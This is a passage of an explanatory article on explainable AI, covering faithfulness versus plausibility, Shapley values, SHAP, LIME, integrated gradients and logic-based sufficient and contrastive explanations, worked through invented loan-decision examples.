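# Explaining AI Models with Mathematical Methods and Human Testing

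## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give people understandable reasons for a machine-learning model's outputs. Banks use machine-learning models to lend, insurers to set premiums, employers to screen candidates and retailers to allocate stock, and in all of these businesses someone eventually asks why the model decided as it did. Researchers have responded with mathematical methods and human tests. Mathematical methods compute an explanation from the model, sometimes with a proof that the explanation has a particular property. Human tests are experiments that measure whether people who receive an explanation understand the model or make better decisions.

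### A loan application

A *model* here is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a number. US bank regulators use the word only for complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). In machine learning, software adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a record of past cases. Each kind of fact that goes in is a *feature*, and the number that comes out is a *prediction*.

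Take an invented applicant who asks a bank for $15,000. The bank's model reads five features.

| Feature | The applicant's value |
|---|---|
| Annual income | $42,000 |
| Existing debt | $18,000 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 2 |
| Time in current job | 14 months |
| Postcode | A district with many past defaults |

The model outputs 0.23 for the applicant, an estimated 23% chance that she will default (fail to repay). The average estimate across the bank's applicants is 8%. The bank declines her because it declines anyone at 20% or above. In symbols, the model is a function *f*, the applicant's data are a list of values *x*, *f*(*x*) = 0.23, and the decision is "decline" whenever *f*(*x*) ≥ 0.20. An explanation can address the estimate or the decision, and the estimate can change without changing the decision. For example, if her estimate fell from 23% to 21%, the bank would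 still decline her.

### Black boxes and readable models

Suppose the bank used a scorecard instead. It adds 3 points for each missed payment and 2 points if debts exceed a third of income, and the bank declines anyone who reaches 7. The applicant scores 8. A clerk can check this on paper and see that with one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have scored 5 and got the loan. The scorecard is a *readable model*, meaning a person can follow its whole calculation. Short decision trees, which lead to an answer through a few yes-or-no questions, are also readable. Researchers usually call such models "inherently interpretable".

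The bank's actual model is a *black-box model* because it adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees, which nobody can follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. By that definition, even the scorecard is a black box to the applicant if the bank keeps it secret.

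When people cannot read a model, they usually use a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after training, often without access to the model's internals. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019) explained a mortgage-default model by changing its inputs and observing its outputs. A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants, while a *local* explanation covers one decision. "The model relies heavily on missed payments" is global. "The model declined this applicant mainly because of her two missed payments" is local, and it could be false even if the global statement is true.

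### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of an explanation that are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's process for reaching its prediction. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. If the bank's letter tells the applicant she was rejected for missed payments, but the model ignores missed payments, the letter is plausible but unfaithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing whether or not the model's prediction is correct.

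Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe a black box's "reasoning" and compare it with the explanation. Researchers use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because an explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere. They hold readable models to the same standard. Researchers regarded attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh one word against another, as readable by design until later experiments cast doubt on that.

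One common proxy is *fidelity*, which measures how often an explanation that is itself a small model gives the same output as the black box. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write it as 1 − *L*(*E*, *B*), where *L* is the average disagreement between the explanation *E* and the black box *B* over the cases that actually occur. They prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong feature. Their proof uses two features that always have equal values, *x*₁ = *x*₂. The black box answers "yes" when *x*₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation is the rule "yes when *x*₁ ≥ 0". The two always agree, so *L* = 0, even though the black box doesn't use *x*₁.

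The same thing could happen at the bank. Its model might decline people purely by postcode, while in the bank's records everyone in the declined districts has missed payments and nobody elsewhere has. The rule "the model declines people who have missed payments" would then match every past decision but still be false. Nobody would find out until someone with a clean record applied from one of those districts.

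Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested this on people. They built a bail model that relied on race and gender, and wrote explanations that matched its outputs at least 97% of the time. Forty-one law students each saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and brought in earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The percentages are rough because each group had only about ten students, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

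The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica mistook a pattern in the scores for the way COMPAS calculates them.

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the black box completely would be the black box, and nobody would need the original. This argument is persuasive against explanations that stand in for the whole model, but less so against narrow local claims. For example, a claim about an applicant such as "With these debts and these missed payments, the model declines her whatever her postcode" can be exactly true even though it describes almost nothing else about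 the model.

People can also draw false conclusions from true statements. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a crude model that predicted Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people its predictions with varying amounts of accurate but irrelevant material, such as the model's overall accuracy, charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. People who saw all of it agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest, and they trusted it more than people who saw the least. No participant fully worked out what the model was doing. The stated accuracy of 93.7% was correct, but participants had no way to know that predicting a pass for everyone would have scored 94.8%.

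### Evidence about the model and evidence about people

A proof about an explanation is evidence about the model or the method that computed the explanation, while an experiment with readers is evidence about people. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, place automated scores such as fidelity between the two. A computer calculates these scores on real models and data without anyone reading the explanation, so they too are evidence about the model or the method.

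The loan case shows how an explanation can satisfy a mathematical guarantee and still mislead the person who reads it. Suppose a method divides the 15 percentage points between the applicant's 23% and the average 8% among her five features: missed payments +7, debt +5, postcode +3, time in job +2, income −2. Suppose too that a theorem guarantees that the shares always add up to the gap. A loan officer reads "debt +5" and tells the applicant that clearing her debt would bring her down to 18%, below the bank's cutoff. She clears it, the bank runs the model again, and the model's output is 21%. The theorem still holds, but it only covers how the method divides the gap, and the officer mistook debt's share for the effect of clearing the debt. An experiment that asked loan officers to predict the model's output from the explanation would have revealed this mistake, which checking the arithmetic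 could not do.

A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, adapted here from text to lending, shows the opposite failure. The bank's screen shows reasons beside each recommendation. When the recommendation is right, the software picks sensible-looking financial reasons at random. When it is wrong, the software picks irrelevant ones, such as branch codes and form numbers. Loan officers soon learn to distrust the irrelevant reasons and overrule the model when it is wrong, so the bank's lending improves. This display would do very well in a human test of decisions, even though the software made up every reason.

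Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. In a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that a guarantee of faithfulness may not help anyone use the explanation. Only a trial with users can show whether it does, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that fewer than 1% of explainable AI papers report one.

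The evidence a company needs depends on how it will use the explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be faithful when a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output. The bank could defend the junk display as a crude warning for its own staff, but it could not put those reasons in a letter to the applicant.

### Who asks, and what they ask

At least five people have a reason to question the decision on this loan, and they want to know different things.

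| Who asks | The question |
|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model learned something wrong, and where do I fix it? |
| Model validator | Does the model work as its documentation claims, and where does it stop working? |
| Loan officer | Should I follow this recommendation for this applicant? |
| Rejected applicant | Why not me, and what would have changed the answer? |
| Regulator | Is the model sound, and does it treat customers lawfully? |

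Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort the people who receive explanations by what they know as well as by what they want. Developers typically know a lot about the software and little about lending, while loan officers typically know a lot about lending and little about the software. Customers often know little about either. The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that technical staff debugging the model used explanations most often.

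A validator checks a model that somebody else built, and may be a member of staff or an outsider. The Federal Reserve describes the job as "effective challenge", which requires expertise, independence from the developers and enough standing to force a change. The Federal Reserve also suggests measures of interpretability as one practical check when a model's theory is hard to assess.

The applicant is asking what *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) calls a "why not" question. This is one of nine categories in its bank of more than 50 questions, drawn from interviews with 20 designers. She does not care how the model treats applicants in general. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, suggests telling a customer like her what would have reversed the result, such as an average debt 15% lower. Some laws also require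 the bank to give her reasons.

An explanation of one customer's decision would be of little use to a regulator. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, point out that a bank manager or regulator may want to understand a model's underlying mechanics and have some assurance that it will keep behaving the same way. Discrimination may show up only when many customers are compared. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, recall the Apple Card case of 2019, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than similar men, although gender was not an explicit input. An explanation of each woman's limit based on her income and debts could have looked reasonable every time.

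These needs can conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formality auditors and regulators require may work against the simplicity ordinary users want. A bank that buys a single explanation tool for all of these groups is likely to leave some of them dissatisfied.

### Origins and vocabulary

Rudin dates the start of the field to the early 1990s or earlier. It grew quickly in the late 2010s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. Lending was an early testing ground. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a 2018 contest on credit risk as the first public challenge in explainable AI that its authors knew of.

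Most research since then has gone into inventing methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. The researchers also surveyed a small group of 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

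Researchers disagree about what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it, and they note that the US standards agency NIST has defined the two the other way round. NIST (2021) argued that they are distinct requirements, but seven of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) considered them interchangeable. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the usage inconsistent. A company that buys an "interpretable" system therefore has to ask whether its staff can read the model itself or only a separate explanation of it.

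## Scoring how much each input contributed

The loan officer who misread "debt +5" was looking at an *attribution score*, a number that shows how much one feature contributed to one output. If a model just added up its weighted features, each score would simply be the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. In most models, though, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing their combined effect among them.

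Take another invented lender, whose model reads two features and outputs an approval score between 0 and 1.

| | Clean payment record | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Low income | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An applicant with a high income and a clean record scores 0.9, which is 0.8 more than an applicant with a low income and missed payments. Going from low to high income adds 0.2 for someone with missed payments (0.1 to 0.3) and 0.4 for someone with a clean record (0.5 to 0.9), so 0.2 and 0.4 are both correct answers to how much of the 0.8 comes from her income.

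### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. The players join one at a time, and each player's share is the average of what they add over every possible order of joining. Income adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its *Shapley value* is 0.3. The clean record adds 0.4 or 0.6, so its value is 0.5, and the two values sum to the total of 0.8.

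For *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The *value function* *v*(*S*) is the total that the features in *S* produce without the others, so the second bracket is what *i* adds when it joins them. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, which is always ½ when there are two features.

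The rule is popular because of a proof that no other rule has all four of the properties usually cited for it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) define these properties in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The scores add up to the gap between the output and the starting point (efficiency). A feature the model never uses gets zero (dummy). Two features that play the same role and have the same values get equal scores (symmetry). If a bank averages two models, each feature's score in the combined model is the average of its scores in the two (linearity).

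Researchers rely on such proofs because attribution scores are hard to test by experiment. A common test is to alter the highest-scoring features and measure how far the output falls. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) concluded in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that no test they could think of would distinguish faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or the effects of feeding the model unusual data.

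### SHAP

Players in a game can play without the absent ones, but a lending model cannot run without an income. Someone has to decide what replaces the missing features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses the model's average output over cases that share the applicant's values for the features in *S*:

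*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*z*) | *z* agrees with *x* on *S* ]

Suppose the lender's four kinds of applicant are equally common. The average output is 0.45 across all applicants, 0.6 among those with high incomes and 0.7 among those with clean records. The applicant's own output is 0.9.

- Income: ½ [(0.6 − 0.45) + (0.9 − 0.7)] = 0.175
- Record: ½ [(0.7 − 0.45) + (0.9 − 0.6)] = 0.275

The two scores add up to 0.45, the gap between this applicant and the average. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this scoring method satisfies a slightly different list of properties. One of them, consistency, means that income's score cannot fall if the lender changes its model so that income adds at least as much as before in every combination.

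An exact calculation needs *v* for every possible set of features. Five features have 32 sets and sixteen have 65,536, and each set requires an average over many cases. Software usually approximates the result by trying only some of the sets and filling in missing features from a small sample of real cases (often about 100) called the *background data*. Some kinds of model have faster methods, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees.

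### LIME and Kernel SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes up cases by switching some of the applicant's features off, gets the black box's output for each one, and fits a small linear model *g* to the results. The weights in *g* are the attribution scores. LIME chooses *g* to minimise

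Σ π(*z*) [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]² + Ω(*g*)

where the sum runs over the made-up cases *z*. The term π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²) makes a case count less as its distance *D* from the applicant grows, and σ sets how quickly. The penalty Ω keeps *g* simple, usually by capping the number of features it can use.

In the loan example, let "off" mean a low income or missed payments. Suppose the fit gives the applicant herself a weight of 1, each case with one feature off a weight of 0.5, and the case with both off a weight of 0.2. The best fit starts from 0 and adds 0.34 for income and 0.54 for the payment record. The total, 0.88, is slightly below the model's 0.9 because a linear model cannot reproduce the extra increase that the two features produce together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, no linear explanation may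 be faithful. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits and showing the result to the user.

Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular choice of weights makes this regression return Shapley values. *Kernel SHAP* gives a case with *k* of the *d* features on a weight of

(*d* − 1) / [ C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*) ]

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*. The weight is infinite when every feature is on or every feature is off, so the linear model has to match the black box exactly in both cases. In the loan example it must equal 0.1 with both features off and 0.9 with both on, and the best fit is then 0.3 for income and 0.5 for the record, the Shapley values.

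Kernel SHAP works with any model, but it can be slow. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes installing it at the car maker BMW, where a model suggests how much of a customer's repair bill the company should cover as goodwill. Explanations took up to 25 seconds and 10 GB of memory, which was acceptable because staff did not need them in real time.

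### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a cheaper calculation, because software can easily compute their *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. The gradient at the applicant's own values can mislead. If extra income stops mattering above $80,000, the gradient for someone on $100,000 is zero, even though her income helped her. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's method, *integrated gradients*, avoids this by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input *x*′ to the applicant *x*:

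IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

In practice this takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

To apply the method to the loan example, let income *h* and record *c* each run from 0 to 1, with *f* = 0.1 + 0.2*h* + 0.4*c* + 0.2*hc*, which matches the table at its four corners. The slope for income, 0.2 + 0.2*c*, rises from 0.2 to 0.4 along the line and averages 0.3. The slope for the record averages 0.5, and both averages equal the Shapley values.

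The two methods can also give different results. Suppose a lender caps each loan at the amount the applicant's income supports or the amount her collateral supports, whichever is smaller. Her income supports $10,000 and her collateral $30,000, so the cap is $10,000. Starting from zero for both, integrated gradients credits the whole $10,000 to income, the lower of the two limits. The Shapley rule credits $5,000 to each, because the cap is zero if either one is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example in abstract form and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

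They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method with certain properties, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected sets of properties that only integrated gradients satisfies. Integrated gradients does not work on ensembles of decision trees, which have no usable gradient, so it could not explain a tree-based credit model.

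### Compared with whom?

The applicant's income has scored 0.3 and 0.175 under the same division rule because the two scores use different comparisons. The first compares her with an applicant who has neither advantage, and the second with the average of all four kinds of applicant. Here are her Shapley values against each kind separately.

| Comparison applicant | Income | Record |
|---|---|---|
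| Low income, missed payments | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Low income, clean record | 0.4 | 0 |
| High income, missed payments | 0 | 0.6 |
| High income, clean record | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 0.175 | 0.275 |

When the applicant is compared with someone who has a low income and lacks a clean record, her record contributes more than her income. If the other person has a low income but a clean record, her income accounts for the whole difference between them and her record contributes nothing. Changing the comparison reverses the ranking of the two inputs, even though the model, the applicant and the decision are the same.

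The last row follows from a result in *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019), which proves that several Shapley-based methods, including Kernel SHAP, average the scores from single comparisons like these. Income's score of 0.175 is low partly because half of the comparison applicants also have high incomes. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) recommends averaging over many real cases in this way instead of comparing with one artificial "average" case.

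However, an average can hide large individual scores. Merrick and Taly explained a bicycle-hire model's forecast of 210 rentals for a particular hour. The hour of day contributed only 3 rentals on average, yet it had the largest score of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the forecast in some comparisons and lowered it in others, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

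The uniqueness proof doesn't help choose a comparison group, because it applies only once the value function is fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" because value functions vary so much. That seems too strong, since the proof still rules out other ways of dividing a given total. But a vendor who advertises "the only fair attribution" leaves out the choice of comparison group, which is the decision that matters most to the applicant.

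Merrick and Taly propose choosing the comparison group deliberately. They explained why a model built on data from the online lender Lending Club rejected a high-income borrower, giving her a default score of 0.28. When she was compared with all applicants, her recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while her income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio contributed 0.00 each. When she was compared only with accepted applicants, new accounts still contributed the most, at 0.11, but the other three rose to between 0.02 and 0.03 each. A borrower who wants to know why she was rejected when others were accepted needs the second comparison, because the first makes her credit score look irrelevant.

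*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses Shapley values to pick the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. These values depend on which accepted applicants the lender uses for comparison. It could compare the refused applicant with everyone who narrowly passed, or give more weight to those who resemble her, and the Shapley rule doesn't determine which to use. If the lender treats several related fields as one reason, the group's score also generally differs from the sum of the separate scores. A lender could therefore try several versions, all with correct numbers, and send the applicant the one that puts the least awkward reason first.

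### Features that move together

High earners tend to have cleaner payment records. When a method keeps an applicant's high income but replaces the payment record, it can draw the replacements from records typical of high earners (realistic replacement) or from the records of all applicants (independent replacement). Researchers call the resulting Shapley values *conditional* for realistic replacement and *marginal* or *interventional* for independent replacement.

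Merrick and Taly show that realistic replacement can give credit to a feature the model ignores. In their example, a removals firm's model recommends every man and no women, regardless of how well they lift. Among the candidates, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who lift badly and 10% are women who lift badly. A man who lifts well gets an output of 1, compared with an average of 0.9. Since every good lifter in the data is a man, fixing "lifts well" raises the average output to 1, exactly as fixing "male" does. Each feature therefore gets 0.05, half the difference. Someone checking the model for discrimination would think that it weighed lifting as heavily as sex.

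With independent replacement, sex gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0. Merrick and Taly prove that this approach always gives zero to a feature the model does not use, which makes it the better choice for checking what a model uses. But a feature that gets zero may still be one the model uses. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) show this with small models in which SHAP gives zero to the only feature that decides the output.

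A weakness of independent replacement is that it can produce combinations of inputs unlike anything in the training data. The removals model has to assess women who lift well, though its data contain none, and a credit model might have to assess a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suspected that such combinations would distort the scores.

Realistic replacement avoids these impossible people, but the lender has to estimate how the features are related. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes this estimate with large models built for tabular data. Using the raw data directly can fail badly. If no other applicant earns exactly $42,317, fixing income at that amount leaves only the applicant herself. If all her values are unique, every feature gets the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi observed this on a diabetes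 model, where adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Without the noise, seven features that the model did not use still received scores.

A buyer cannot tell from the name "SHAP" which kind of replacement the software uses. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with realistic replacement, then assume that the features are independent in order to compute it. TreeSHAP's assumption was unclear enough that Sundararajan and Najmi had to email Lundberg to ask about it.

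### How often the scores disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan denial in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against the denial.

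The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. On a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, the reoffending tool, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. LIME and Kernel SHAP disagreed much less on photographs, where their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. When the researchers asked practitioners how they settled such conflicts, most either cited a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know.

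Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In the loan example, LIME gave scores of 0.34 and 0.54 and SHAP gave 0.175 and 0.275, but both ranked the record first. Disagreement about a score's sign or the top feature is more serious, because people read those.

The same method can also give different results when it is rerun. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same trained model and the same people, changing only the random sample of 100 background cases and other random steps in the calculation. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs ranked different features first 42.9% of the time for one type of neural network. With the same type of network on two much smaller datasets, one of them German Credit, the usual top feature stayed first in 96–97% of runs. The scores themselves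 changed little, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that they were often so close that a small shift was enough to reorder the features.

Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident. Replacing the random cases with a summary of typical ones made the scores much steadier, but they often differed consistently from those computed with the full data. Hwang and colleagues advise companies to run SHAP several times and report the spread. Merrick and Taly offer a standard confidence interval, the mean score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation / √*N*) for *N* comparison cases. With 100 cases, the interval for the hour of day in the bicycle model ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so it was unclear whether the hour raised or lowered the prediction. With the full test data, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1.

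It is unclear whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found LIME the most stable method on German Credit, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable on other data. A company would have to check which is more stable on its own model.

Choices made in preparing the data also affect contribution scores. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that replacing exact ages with age bands can change how important age appears. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that banding changed the model's decision in only 0.8–5.8% of cases but materially changed the SHAP scores in a large majority of cases. The ranking of the features barely changed, and rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than banding did.

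Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that which feature scores highest can change depending on whether the method explains a probability or a yes-or-no decision. In the loan example, suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.6, and the method explains the approval (1 for yes, 0 for no). Compared with an applicant who has neither advantage, income and record now get 0.5 each, because approval requires both. If the cutoff were 0.4, the record would get 1 and income 0.

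Retraining or replacing the model can change the scores too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP scores differ by model type even among models that make the same predictions. Two models can reach the same answers in different ways, so this need not be a fault in SHAP. But a customer who was refused could be given different reasons after a software update, even though the decision stayed the same.

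### What the scores are good for

Attribution scores have helped people find errors in data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to sort online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-back messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages. After the researchers removed many such clues and retrained the model, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. People with no background in machine learning also improved the model by using LIME's output to choose words to delete.

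In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment shows that a rough explanation can be enough to make people suspect the right flaw, but it is weak evidence about subtler problems because the researchers had planted an obvious flaw and used no comparison group.

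Someone debugging a model can check a suspicion by opening the data, or by deleting the word and retraining. If LIME had pointed to a harmless word, the developers would have wasted only a few hours. An applicant who receives a list of reasons can't check them in these ways. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They prove that SHAP scores reveal nothing further about a decision tree's predictions unless the tree's depth is limited, but they consider this less of a problem for debugging and exploring data than for legal or safety-critical uses.

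Defenders of attribution can fairly say that much of the criticism concerns how people set the methods up. Létoffé and colleagues, who are among SHAP's harshest critics, blame its value function and keep the Shapley rule in their proposed alternative. Merrick and Taly regard dependence on a comparison group as normal, because people usually explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with an expected one. The question "Why did she get 0.28?" has no single answer until a comparison is added, as in "Why did she get 0.28 when accepted applicants average 0.05?" Shapley values can answer that second question with a margin of error. This defence is convincing only if the company states the comparison group, the kind of replacement and the margin of error alongside the scores.

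Staff may still prefer a simpler explanation. At BMW, Haas and colleagues surveyed 23 people who used, built or checked the goodwill model. Shown four presentations of the SHAP results, about half chose a written one that ranked the features without showing their scores. All groups agreed that the explanations increased their trust in the system and would help them finish cases faster. The survey did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved. Haas and colleagues also warn that the added trust could lead staff to rely on the model too much.

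## Proving which inputs settle a decision and which changes reverse it

A loan applicant may learn that her missed payments added 7 percentage points to her estimated risk, but still not know whether they were enough to get her rejected or whether she would have got the loan without them. Both questions have exact answers because a trained model is a fixed calculation. In *logic-based explanation*, researchers write the model as mathematical constraints and use software to prove the answers.

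### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't) or both a high income and a clean payment record, and refuses everyone else. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) use the same rule in abstract form in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. The lender refuses an applicant with a low income, missed payments and no guarantor.

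A *sufficient set* is a minimal set of her feature values that guarantees the refusal whatever the other features are. Let *v* be her values, *c* the decision and *f* the function that returns the decision. A set *S* guarantees the decision if

for every possible *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*) = *c*

A sufficient set of features is minimal if leaving out any one of them would mean the decision is no longer guaranteed. Most papers call a minimal set an "abductive explanation". This applicant has two sufficient sets. The lender refuses her at any income if she has missed payments and no guarantor, and it refuses her whatever her payment record if she has a low income and no guarantor.

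A *contrastive set* is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision while all the others stay fixed. A set *Y* can alter the decision if

for some possible *x*: *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* outside *Y*, and *f*(*x*) ≠ *c*

She has two of these as well.

| Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|
| Low income, no guarantor | Guarantor |
| Missed payments, no guarantor | Income and payment record |

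Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If two such sets shared none, some change to the contrastive set would reverse the decision while the sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts the sufficient set's guarantee. Conversely, any group of features that overlaps every contrastive set guarantees the decision, because fixing that group blocks every way of reversing it. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the *minimal hitting sets* of the contrastive sets, meaning the minimal sets that overlap all of them, and the contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. Once software has found all the sets of one kind, it can compute all the sets of the other kind without using the model again.

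It also follows that changing one feature can reverse the decision if that feature appears in every sufficient set. The missing guarantor appears in all of them, so finding a guarantor would be enough to get this applicant approved.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a sufficient set is a deletion algorithm.

1. Fix every feature at the applicant's value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
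3. Ask a solver whether the free features could now take values that change the decision.
4. If they could not, leave the feature free. If they could, fix it again.
5. Repeat until the algorithm has tried every feature.

For the refused applicant, the algorithm first frees income. With missed payments and no guarantor, she would be refused at any income, so income stays free. The algorithm then frees her payment record too. A high income and a clean record together would get her approved, so it fixes the record again. Freeing the guarantor would also allow an approval, so that stays fixed too. The algorithm returns missed payments and no guarantor. If it had started with the payment record, it would have returned low income and no guarantor instead.

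The features must be freed to vary one at a time, or with some check on their joint effect. Freeing either income or the payment record alone preserves the guarantee that the decision won't change, but freeing both does not.

A *solver* is a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that none exist. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes the constraints for boosted trees, a common type of credit model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then statement, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50,000, this tree outputs 1", and another constraint adds up the trees' outputs. The software then adds constraints that hold the still-fixed features at their values and require the opposite of the model's decision. If the solver finds a solution, the fixed values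 don't guarantee the decision. If it proves that there is none, the feature can stay free.

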